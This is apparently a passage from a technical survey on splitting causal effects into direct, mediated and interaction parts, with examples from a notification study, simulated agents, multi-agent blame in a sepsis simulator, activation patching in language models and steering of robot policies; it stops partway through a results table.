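This is the states-first split. Its parts add up to the total effect by definition, and it counts the interaction in the immediate effect. To calculate the interaction, Ge and colleagues would also need B10, the average mood if interns received notifications on one day after receiving none on earlier days.

They also separate the part of each effect that works through activity and sleep from the part that does not. The estimates below compare two notification policies against sending no notifications. One policy sends them at random, as in the study, and the other sends them depending on the previous day's mood. Standard errors are in brackets.

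| Effect on mood | Random notifications | Notifications based on mood |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate, not through activity or sleep** | −0.007 (0.007) | 0.018 (0.006) |
| **Immediate, through activity and sleep** | −0.000 (0.001) | −0.001 (0.001) |
| **Delayed, not through activity or sleep** | −0.085 (0.034) | 0.077 (0.030) |
| **Delayed, through activity and sleep** | −0.008 (0.004) | −0.005 (0.005) |
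| **Total** | −0.100 (0.041) | 0.090 (0.037) |

For the random notifications, the delayed effects add up to −0.093, or 93% of the total. An analyst who compared mood only on days with and without a notification would have found almost no effect. An earlier analysis of the study suggests that the total is negative because notifications lowered the mood of interns whose score was already above 6, as it was on most days.

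This led Ge and colleagues to evaluate the policy that depends on mood. Its total effect is positive, and about four fifths of that effect is delayed. However, they estimated the policy from the same data they used to evaluate it, which may make the policy look better than it is.

The immediate effect is well supported because notifications were assigned at random. Whether an intern received one on a given day did not depend on their mood the day before, so the days without a notification show how the original policy performs at the new policy's states. B01 is the average mood on those days, and B11 is the average on all days.

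The delayed effect is much harder to estimate because it depends on B00, the average mood if interns never received notifications. The chance of an intern receiving none for 180 days is 0.25^180, or less than 1 in 10^108, so Ge and colleagues cannot estimate B00 from interns with that history. Instead, they reweight individual days by how often each mood would occur under the original policy, and combine this with a model of later moods. The combined estimate tolerates errors in some of its component models, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor distorts the results and that the previous day's mood captures all the relevant history.

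A rough check suggests that this last assumption matters. Notifications shift average mood by 0.100, and they shift the average state by the same amount because the state is the previous day's mood. If mood on a day without a notification depends linearly on mood the day before, a delayed effect of −0.093 means that 93% of any change in mood carries over to the next day. Some of this carry-over may be real, but some interns are happier than others, so their scores are high day after day. Ge and colleagues assume that all interns' moods follow the same process, which can make these stable differences look like carry-over and exaggerate the delayed effect. In a simulator, a researcher could run the original policy for all six months and measure B00 directly.

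## Simulated decision problems that unfold over many steps

In a simulator, a researcher can switch an edit on or off at any step of a run. Over T steps there are 2^T on-off schedules, which is 8 for three steps and more than a million for twenty. The researcher can run any of them, since each new state follows from what the agent did before, whether the edit was on or off at the time.

The four averages use few of these schedules. F(001) is the expected score at step 3 when the edit is off for two steps and then on. Step 3 contributes F(000) to B00, F(001) to B10, F(110) to B01 and F(111) to B11. The averages don't use the other four schedules, such as 100 and 011, so the split into direct and state-mediated effects can't show which earlier steps took the agent into new states.

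In a simple example, an agent can get a coin in three steps by picking up a lamp, opening the door of a dark room, and taking the coin inside. It does each of these only while the edit is on. It needs the lamp both to find the door and to see the coin. If taking the coin at step 3 scores 1, F(111) is 1 and the other seven values of F are 0.

A researcher can divide the total effect among the steps by switching the edit on at one step after another and recording each gain. The gains always sum to the total. In this example, however, the entire gain appears at whichever step is switched on last, so the division depends on the order. Three steps allow 3! = 6 orders, and ten steps allow 3,628,800. The number of interactions also grows with the number of steps. Measured from the unedited agent, the total for three steps is the sum of three single-step effects, three interactions between pairs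 of steps, and one interaction among all three. Here only the three-way interaction differs from zero.

### Counting the paths through two mediators

Statisticians meet the same growth in numbers when a treatment acts through several variables in sequence. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, consider a treatment with two mediators, M1 and M2, where M1 can affect M2. They write the outcome as

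Y(x, M1(x′), M2(x″, M1(x‴))).

Each x marks a place where the treatment enters, and each place can be on or off separately. If the edit is the treatment, M1 is whether the agent has the lamp, and M2 is whether the door is open, the four places correspond to four paths:

| Place | Path | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | Direct | The edit makes the agent take the coin |
| **x′** | Through M1 alone | The lamp lets the agent see the coin |
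| **x″** | Through M2 alone | The edit makes the agent open the door |
| **x‴** | Through M1 and then M2 | The lamp lets the agent find the door |

The effect along a path is the change in the outcome when that path's place goes from off to on and the other three stay fixed. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fix the other three, so each path effect has eight versions. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Daniel and colleagues show that exactly 24 of these always equal the total effect, one for each order in which the four places can be switched on. With n mediators, there are (2ⁿ)! exact decompositions, which is 2 for one mediator, 24 for two and 40,320 for three.

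The four path effects need not sum to the total effect when each is measured from the untreated condition. In the lamp example, each is zero and the total is 1. Daniel and colleagues still consider these versions the easiest to interpret in many studies. They point out that Albert and Nelson, in 2011, reported each such effect as a proportion of the sum of all four. Since that sum generally differs from the total effect, the results aren't proportions of the total.

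The choice among 24 decompositions may still make little practical difference. Daniel and colleagues estimated how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme, using data on 1,275 men from Izhevsk in Russia. The total effect was 7.6 mmHg. The eight versions of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and those of the effect through the enzyme alone from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, so all 24 decompositions were similar. They found only weak evidence of interactions, and the versions should agree when interactions are weak.

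### A lamp that is both present and absent

The lamp example has three steps but four places for the edit, because the lamp matters at both step 2 and step 3. Of the 16 ways to set the four places, 8 give x′ and x‴ the same value, and these are the 8 on-off schedules. No schedule produces the other 8, in which the agent has the lamp when it looks for the door but not when it looks for the coin, or the reverse.

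Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like the lamp a **recanting witness**, after a witness who changes his story, because it takes the value it would have with the treatment along one path and the value it would have without the treatment along another. They prove that even a full set of controlled experiments can't in general determine a path effect that involves such a variable. Experiments are enough if there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes.

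Their medical example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose an investigator wants to know AZT's effect on survival if patients took only as many antibiotics as they would have without the drug. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

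A version of the lamp example with some chance in it shows what goes wrong. This time the edit acts only at step 1. The original agent opens the left drawer and the edited agent opens the right one, and opening either drawer locks the other. An agent that finds a lamp goes on to open the door and take the coin. The left drawer holds a lamp in two thirds of runs and the right drawer in one third, but there are two ways to fill the drawers at those rates. The probabilities are the ones that Avin and colleagues use in their proof:

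| | One-lamp version | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamp in the left drawer only** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Lamp in the right drawer only** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Lamp in both** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Lamp in neither** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Total effect of the edit** | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Effect through the door alone** | −2/3 | −1/3 |

To calculate the effect through the door alone, we let the agent find the door if the right drawer holds a lamp and see the coin if the left drawer does. It takes the coin only when both drawers hold a lamp, which never happens in the one-lamp version and happens a third of the time in the mixed version. The original agent succeeds two thirds of the time. Because each run reveals the contents of only one drawer, we cannot tell the two versions apart, however many runs we observe.

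This obstacle arises in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, which adds explicit interaction terms. The total effect has ten parts when the mediators are unordered and nine when they are ordered. In *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect*, Gao, Li and Luo (2020) show that the ordered case has one fewer because two of the interactions can't be measured separately, although their sum can. To avoid this problem in longer chains, they use only quantities in which each mediator has one value throughout.

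B10 and B01 meet this requirement. Each comes from a single recording, and the researcher needs to know only the share of steps in each state, not what the other agent would have met in the same run. Statisticians have moved toward similar measures. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) describes "interventional" effects, which replace a person's own mediator value with a random draw from a group's distribution. But statisticians still study path effects, and *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) defines them for treatments that recur, as an edit does at every step.

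### Sharing random numbers between runs

Inside a simulator, the researcher can look in both drawers. Whether the answer means anything then depends on how the simulator produces chance events. Most simulators use an algorithm that turns a starting number, the **seed**, into a fixed sequence of apparently random numbers. Researchers often give the original and edited runs the same seed, so that both agents have the same luck. The noise in the difference between two outcomes is

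Var(Y_1 − Y_0) = Var(Y_1) + Var(Y_0) − 2 Cov(Y_1, Y_0),

so shared luck makes the comparison more precise if it moves both outcomes in the same direction.

Two runs that start from the same seed can still differ in events unrelated to the intervention. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulators take every random number from one central sequence, so an intervention that adds or removes a single draw shifts all the later ones. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that paired runs quickly lose their covariance after the first difference between them. Researchers can prevent this by tying each random number to a particular event, such as one person contacting another at a given time. For an agent in a maze, they could tie each number to the step and the kind of draw.

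Sharing random numbers changes only the precision of the estimates of the total effect and the four averages. In the mixed version of the drawers, it halves the variance of the difference, from 4/9 to 2/9. In the one-lamp version, it doubles the variance to 8/9, because a draw that helps one agent hurts the other.

For a path effect with a recanting witness, sharing changes the effect itself. If the researcher reads both drawers in the same run, the effect through the door is −2/3 or −1/3, depending on the version. If the researcher fills the second drawer with a fresh draw, both drawers hold a lamp with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the effect is −4/9 in either version. Daniel and colleagues handle the corresponding uncertainty in human data by varying how much of the unexplained variation in M1 is common to the treated and untreated conditions, from none to all. Their blood-pressure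 results hardly changed, but the drawer example shows that the change can be larger.

### Is memory part of the network or the state?

Many agents, unlike the maze network, carry information from one step to the next, such as internal activations, private notes or, for a language model, the transcript so far. The researcher has to decide whether to count this information as part of the network or part of the state.

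Suppose an agent writes itself a note at step 1 and follows it at step 2. The original agent writes "left" and the edited agent writes "right". Turning right at step 2 scores 1 and turning left scores 0, so the total effect of the edit is 1. The environment looks the same to both agents until they turn. If the note counts as state, the researcher replays it unchanged. Both policies obey whatever note they receive, so at step 2 the direct effect is 0 and the state-mediated effect is 1. If the note counts as part of the network, each policy writes its own note from the recorded observations, so the direct effect is 1 and the state-mediated effect is 0.

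Treating memory as part of the network makes sense for private notes, which the researcher can regenerate without involving the environment. It works badly for a full transcript, because if the edited model rewrote its earlier commands, the environment's recorded replies would no longer match them. Counting the transcript as state avoids this problem, but the direct effect then excludes any effect the edit had by changing the model's earlier text.

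Language models usually store intermediate results for earlier text to save computation. Results stored while the edit was on can still reflect it after the researcher switches it off. To measure the original policy on the edited agent's transcript, the researcher has to recompute these results without the edit.

### Changing one action in a recorded run

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) tested a related decomposition in simulators. They take a recorded run with one or more agents, change a single action, and ask how the outcome would have differed. The change can affect the outcome through the agents' later actions and through the environment's state transitions.

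Their definitions vary these two routes separately, much as B10 and B01 do for policy and states. Let C_ij be the expected outcome, where i is 1 if the environment responds to the changed action and j is 1 if the agents' later actions are those they would have taken after the change. C00 is then the recorded outcome, and C11 is the expected outcome when the action is changed and both the environment and the agents respond.

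| Effect | What the researcher does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | Change the action and let the run continue | C11 − C00 |
| **Agent-specific** | Keep the original action, but use the later actions that would have followed the changed one | C01 − C00 |
| **State-specific** | Change the action, but keep the recorded later actions | C10 − C00 |
| **Reverse state-specific** | Start from the changed run, keep its later actions, and put the original action back | C01 − C11 |

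The agent-specific and state-specific effects both start from the recorded run, so their sum leaves out the interaction. Triantafyllou and colleagues restore equality by reversing one of them, as Pearl did in 2001:

C11 − C00 = (C01 − C00) − (C01 − C11).

This split puts the interaction in the part that passes through the states.

The first test used a gridworld where two trained agents carry coloured objects to delivery points, following instructions from a language model. Some cells impose a random penalty, which is much lower if the agent's object matches the cell's colour. In the recorded run, both agents picked up pink objects. The intervention made one of them take a green object instead, and the language model then sent it to the green delivery point by a different route.

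The average penalties listed in the paper's appendix show why the separate effects fail to add up. Each route crosses four coloured cells:

| | Pink route | Green route |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrying pink** | C00 = −60 | C01 = −160 |
| **Carrying green** | C10 = −200 | C11 = −40 |

Switching both object and route saves 20 points. Switching only the route costs 100, and switching only the object costs 140, so the separate effects predict a loss of 240. The reverse state-specific effect is −160 − (−40) = −120, and −100 − (−120) gives the correct 20. (This calculation leaves out delivery rewards, discounting and the luck of the recorded run.)

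In Triantafyllou and colleagues' own estimates, which use the discounted total reward, the agent-specific and state-specific effects also did not sum to the total. The version with the reverse effect did, necessarily, because they calculated the reverse effect by subtracting the same returns that appear in the formula.

They then changed the language model's instruction instead of the agent's choice, telling the agent to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but now all of it passed through the agents' later actions, and both state-specific effects were zero. This is because the instruction can't affect the grid directly, and picking up the object had become one of the later actions. As with the agent's note, moving the boundary changed the split but not the total.

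### The clinician and the AI

Their other simulator models the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Had the clinician overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. The two agents' later actions account for 0.374 of this and the patient's states for 0.446. The 0.446 is how much the probability of success would fall if the later actions stayed as they were in the changed run but the patient's body had responded to the original treatment.

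Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.374 further, between the clinician and the AI, using a quantity from their earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024). It is calculated by letting some agents respond to the changed action while the others repeat their recorded actions. They suggest using this division to assign blame. A clinician who doesn't know the AI system well might foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how it alters the AI's later recommendations. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10, excluding the 26.5% attributed to the AI.

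When each agent's effect is measured separately, the effects again do not add up to the total. The researchers generated 600 failed runs and kept the 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the separate clinician and AI effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. That is the worst case and does not show the typical gap. The sample also contains only actions with very large total effects.

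The Shapley value gives shares that sum correctly. Here, it averages what each agent's responses add with and without the other agent responding. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the joint effect, an agent that never adds anything gets zero, agents that add the same amount get equal shares, and each share depends only on what that agent adds and never falls when those additions rise. In the simulator, the shares changed sensibly: the clinician's share fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. However, each additional agent doubles the number of combinations to evaluate.

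### From one changed action to an edited policy

These experiments are good evidence that the sum of separately measured effects can differ greatly from their joint effect in a sequential problem. But their numbers don't carry over directly to an edited agent, because Triantafyllou and colleagues change one action and then let every agent follow its usual policy, whereas an edit changes the policy at every step.

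The policies in the sepsis simulator stay the same after step 10, so later actions change only because the agents encounter different states. For an edited agent, the effect of such actions on later scores would be state-mediated. The 0.374 is therefore not a direct effect in the sense of B10 − B00, and the 0.446 is only part of what a state-mediated effect would include.

The results also depend on an assumption about chance. In the agent-specific effect, later actions respond to the patient's state after the new treatment, while the patient's body responds to the old treatment. The state just after step 10 is therefore a recanting witness. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming **noise monotonicity**. They represent the randomness in each event by one hidden number and rank the possible results. A higher number must never lead to a lower-ranked result, whatever state and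 actions came before.

For the two drawers, the assumption selects the mixed version, where one hidden number between 0 and 1 can put a lamp in the left drawer when it is above 1/3 and in the right drawer when it is above 2/3. The one-lamp version violates the assumption because any change in the number that puts a lamp in one drawer must empty the other. Observed data can't test the assumption, since a model that satisfies it can reproduce the probabilities of any such decision problem.

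In the gridworld, the researchers built the penalties to satisfy the monotonicity assumption, and their estimates agreed with the true values within the standard errors. They had no access to the causal model behind the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other random rankings of the results and reached similar conclusions. This suggests that the choice of ranking matters little, but all five analyses still relied on monotonicity. Comparing on-off schedules for an edit doesn't require the assumption, because each schedule is an ordinary run of the simulator.

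## Controlled experiments inside a single pass through a network

Even in a simulator, chance affects what an agent encounters. Researchers who study the inside of a language model can remove both chance and the environment. They give the model a fixed text and replace any intermediate number as it calculates its prediction for the next word. The same input always gives the same output, and no hidden factor can distort the comparison, because the researchers can read and set every number in the network. Separately measured effects often fail to add up to the total even here, so noisy or confounded data cannot fully explain the failures in records of patients and countries.

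### Patching in two directions

Most language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each word, or piece of a word, through a series of layers. Each layer contains several **attention heads**, which move information between words, and an **MLP**, a small network that processes each word separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, the **residual stream**, which every later layer takes as input.

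**Activation patching** replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find which components lead the model to answer "Rome", a researcher uses the Colosseum prompt as the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs it again on one prompt while overwriting a chosen component's output with the saved output from the other. Later layers compute from the altered value. The researcher records how the final output changes and repeats this for the next component.

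The usual measure of the output is the **logit difference**, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching cannot detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as one that encodes that the answer should be a place.

**Denoising** inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the answer. **Noising** inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Together with the two unpatched runs, this gives four outputs. In the labels below, the first digit stands for the prompt the network runs on and the second for the prompt the component's activation comes from, with 0 for corrupted and 1 for clean:

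| | Component's corrupted activation | Component's clean activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Network runs on corrupted prompt** | Y00: corrupted run | Y01: denoising |
| **Network runs on clean prompt** | Y10: noising | Y11: clean run |

The denoising effect is Y01 − Y00 and the noising effect is Y11 − Y10. They have the same form as the two versions of the state-mediated effect, with the prompt in place of the policy and the component in place of the states. Denoising therefore measures a pure indirect effect and noising a total indirect effect. The direction of the patch determines the reference condition, and the two effects differ by the interaction.

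### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda show how different the two directions can be with a circuit of three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C affects the output. Let A and B both be active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. In an AND circuit, the output is 1 only if both are active. In an OR circuit, one is enough. Patching A alone gives:

| | Y00 | Y01 | Y10 | Y11 | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
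|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| **OR** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the AND circuit, activating A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still inactive, so a researcher who used only denoising would miss both A and B. In the OR circuit, switching A off in the clean run has no effect because B is still active, so a researcher who used only noising would miss both.

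Changing the whole prompt raises the output by 1 in either circuit. For the AND circuit, the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero, as in the example of the door and the coin. For the OR circuit, they are both 1, so their sum is twice the total.

Denoising can also be misleading when one component comes after another. In an example invented by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved output already reflects both words, but denoising the head alone does not. The result for the neuron could easily suggest that the head is irrelevant, although noising shows that the answer depends on it.

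### From gender bias to the Hydra effect

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the distinction between direct and indirect effects to language models. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which is about 93. For the direct effect, they change the prompt but hold a component of the model at its old value. For the indirect effect, they keep the prompt and give the component the value it would have with "man". Both measurements start from the unaltered prompt, so their sum leaves out the interaction between the two changes.

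For attention heads in GPT-2, the direct and indirect effects summed to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues called this surprising in such a nonlinear model. They replaced "she" with "he" in sentences about people in two occupations. They also measured each head's indirect effect with the prompt altered and unaltered, and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04 to the two sets of measurements. The line explained 78% of the variation, so the measurements matched well on average but less well for particular heads and sentences.

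Their results for individual neurons were very different. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects.

The choice of scale may explain much of this gap. Contributions that add to a logit difference multiply a ratio of probabilities. An effect of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, which is the same as adding about 4.7 to the logit difference. If 100 neurons each added 0.047, each would have a separate effect of 0.048, and these effects would sum to only 4.8, even though the neurons don't interact on the logit scale. This check is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts, but the gap alone is weak evidence that the neurons interact.

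McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a different reason why a component's importance depends on the method. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual-recall prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output straight into logits, and its total effect by replacing that output with one from another prompt and letting later layers respond.

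The researchers expected the replacement to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggested, because later layers would also lose useful input. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely answer also lowered it less. The researchers named this compensation after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one. It occurred even though the network was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might encourage it to develop backups.

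Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, if a layer normally adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, removing it has a direct effect of −2.0, later layers restore 1.4, and the total effect is −0.6. Here the direct effect and the response of later layers do add up to the total, because that response is the total minus the direct effect.

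An interaction appears when the researcher also removes the backup. Suppose the backup is a single later layer that supplies all of the 1.4 when the first layer is removed and nothing when it is intact. Removing the backup alone then has no effect, and removing the first layer alone lowers the output by 0.6. Removing both lowers it by 2.0, so the pair behaves like an imperfect OR circuit.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. A layer that always cancelled a fixed fraction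 of that output would weaken a patch's effect without causing an interaction, because its response would be linear.

### *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies VanderWeele's three-way split to activation patching. It proves that the total effect of changing the prompt is the sum of the pure indirect effect through the patched component, the pure direct effect around it, and the interaction. Denoising measures only the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction.

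They call the noising result the "natural indirect effect", a name that Vig and colleagues had given to the version without the interaction. Noising is now the usual way to rank components, so most rankings include the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that the interaction has been present in every activation patching study. This is an overstatement if it refers to the published estimates, because by their own proposition denoising leaves the interaction out.

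Some studies also cannot detect an interaction because of how they calculate the parts. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used denoising to study how telling a model to act as, say, a good student or an Asian student changes its answers to multiple-choice questions. They calculate a component's indirect effect by subtracting its direct effect from the total effect of the patch. The two parts therefore sum to the total by definition, and the indirect effect includes any interaction.

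Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two directions on five tasks, using three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ranked all attention heads by each method and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, 0.603 on a task about gender bias, and 0.513 on a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. On the year task, the correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

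The most detailed results come from indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same structure but uses three different names, so no name is repeated. The rank correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Wang and colleagues had already identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name as the score. The table gives average effects for five heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

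| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L9H9** | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| **L9H6** | Copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| **L5H5** | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |
| **L8H6** | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 |
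| **L10H7** | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head L9H6 ranks second of all 144 heads by denoising and 142nd by noising. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run shifts the prediction towards the correct name, but so does removing that output from a clean run. The same reversal of sign occurs in 6 of the circuit's 26 heads, and in 16 heads the interaction is larger than the denoising effect.

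The score is a difference between logits, so a ceiling on probabilities cannot explain these interactions, and the nonlinearity lies inside the network. However, for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its average, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any single prompt.

### What determines the size of the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the interaction:

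interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output when the prompt changes from corrupted to clean, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by other routes. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the final score, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how sharply the later layers' response curves.

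The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if later layers respond linearly. Like the interaction for an edited agent, it scales with the product of the two changes, so halving both divides it by four if the curvature stays the same. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of six heads from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

This explains why the two directions agree when the prompts are nearly identical. It may also explain the small interactions that Vig and colleagues found when they changed a single pronoun. The interaction also often disappears in networks built with Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into transformers so that researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings they know. In 99 of 129 such networks, no interaction exceeded 0.00001, so a method that performs well on them may still fail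 on a trained model.

Patching several components together adds interactions among them. For the 26 heads in the circuit, the effects of denoising each head separately sum to 3.51, and the effects of noising each separately sum to 5.66. Noising all 26 together lowers the score by 4.75, which matches neither sum.

Some pairs of components resemble the AND and OR circuits. Heads L5H5 and L8H6 work in sequence, and their separate noising effects sum to 2.30, but their joint effect is only about 1.79 because removing one already makes the other less useful. In the task about years, removing one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the next lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each partly compensates when the other is removed.

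The interaction can make a larger intervention do less damage. Removing the circuit alone lowers the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because those heads then favour the wrong name. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

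### Can a better method remove the interaction?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider several remedies and find drawbacks to each. Denoising avoids the interaction, but it misses heads that matter only in combination with others. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. All nine rank among the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at 19th.

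Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rank correlation rises to 0.919. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the comparison is of little use for studying how the model detects one. Four of the nine heads, including L5H5, drop out of the top 26 even with noising.

Controlling for every interaction would require patching every combination of components. This isn't feasible even for GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

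They therefore propose no correction and recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic, citing Ikram and VanderWeele's argument that it can be informative. For a single component, noising already requires a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run, so only one more patched run is needed to get the fourth output. Patching software often offers both noising and denoising. The procedures are symmetric, but the results are not interchangeable. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising by default and describes denoising as "the symmetric choice".

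The sign of the interaction is a less reliable guide to what a component does. A negative sign could suggest that a head has a backup, as in the OR circuit. Wang and colleagues identified four backup heads that behave like the heads that copy the correct name, and all four have negative interactions. Yet when Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the main copying heads, the effects of three of the four backup heads hardly changed. The interaction for one head combines its relationships with the rest of the network, and only patching groups of heads can separate those relationships.

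### From components to states

The sizes of these interactions do not carry over to an agent acting in an environment. In these experiments, the mediator is the output of a network component and the text stays fixed throughout the run, so nothing corresponds to the change in how often an agent visits each state. That change can grow as small differences in behaviour accumulate over many steps. The cause also differs, since it is a change of prompt in these experiments and a change inside the network for an edited agent.

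Patching can also create combinations of activations that the network would never produce on its own, which *reward-lens* lists as a limitation of the method. Some of the measured interaction may come from the network's response to these unusual combinations. Replay is less prone to this problem because an agent actually reached every recorded state, but the original policy may still respond oddly to states it would never have reached on its own.

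The algebra and the dependence on direction do carry over. Giving the original policy the edited agent's states corresponds to denoising, and giving the edited policy the original agent's states corresponds to noising.

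## Experiments on steered agents acting in an environment

Researchers who patch activations inside a network often do so in both directions. No published study appears to have done the equivalent for an edited agent, which would mean replaying the original agent's recording through the edited network and the edited agent's recording through the original network. Most experiments compare free runs with and without the edit, so they measure only B00 and B11, which give the total effect but not the direct and environment-mediated effects separately.

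A few studies come closer. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) feeds text written by the original model to the steered model and measures how much the two models' predictions differ at each token (a word or piece of a word). Like B10 − B00, this compares the two policies at the original states, but it measures how much the policy changes rather than how much a score changes. The paper notes that this measurement misses some of the change in what the steered model goes on to write.

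*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) compares a robot's main policy with a small network trained to imitate it, but only within the process that turns random noise into an action. The two agree about equally well along the steered path (a cosine similarity of 0.946) and along the main policy's own path (0.935).

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) replayed the same recordings through three robot policies that follow a person, then repeated the test on two of the policies' own recordings, with similar results. But the policies were three different networks, and the researchers were looking for traces of the robot's motion in the activations, so they did not score the actions.

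### Constant and adaptive edits in robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered one such model, OpenVLA, to move a simulated arm higher or faster during LIBERO benchmark tasks. They picked ten neurons associated with words such as "up" and "left" and held their activations at 5, 10 or 20 at every step.

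They also tested two controllers that adjust the value during a run. The PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, responds to the gap between the arm's current and target height or speed, to the gap accumulated so far, and to how quickly the gap is changing. The other controller learns its adjustments by reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards for both steering the arm and completing the task. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the success rates were:

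| Edit | Steering height | Steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71.4% | 71.4% |
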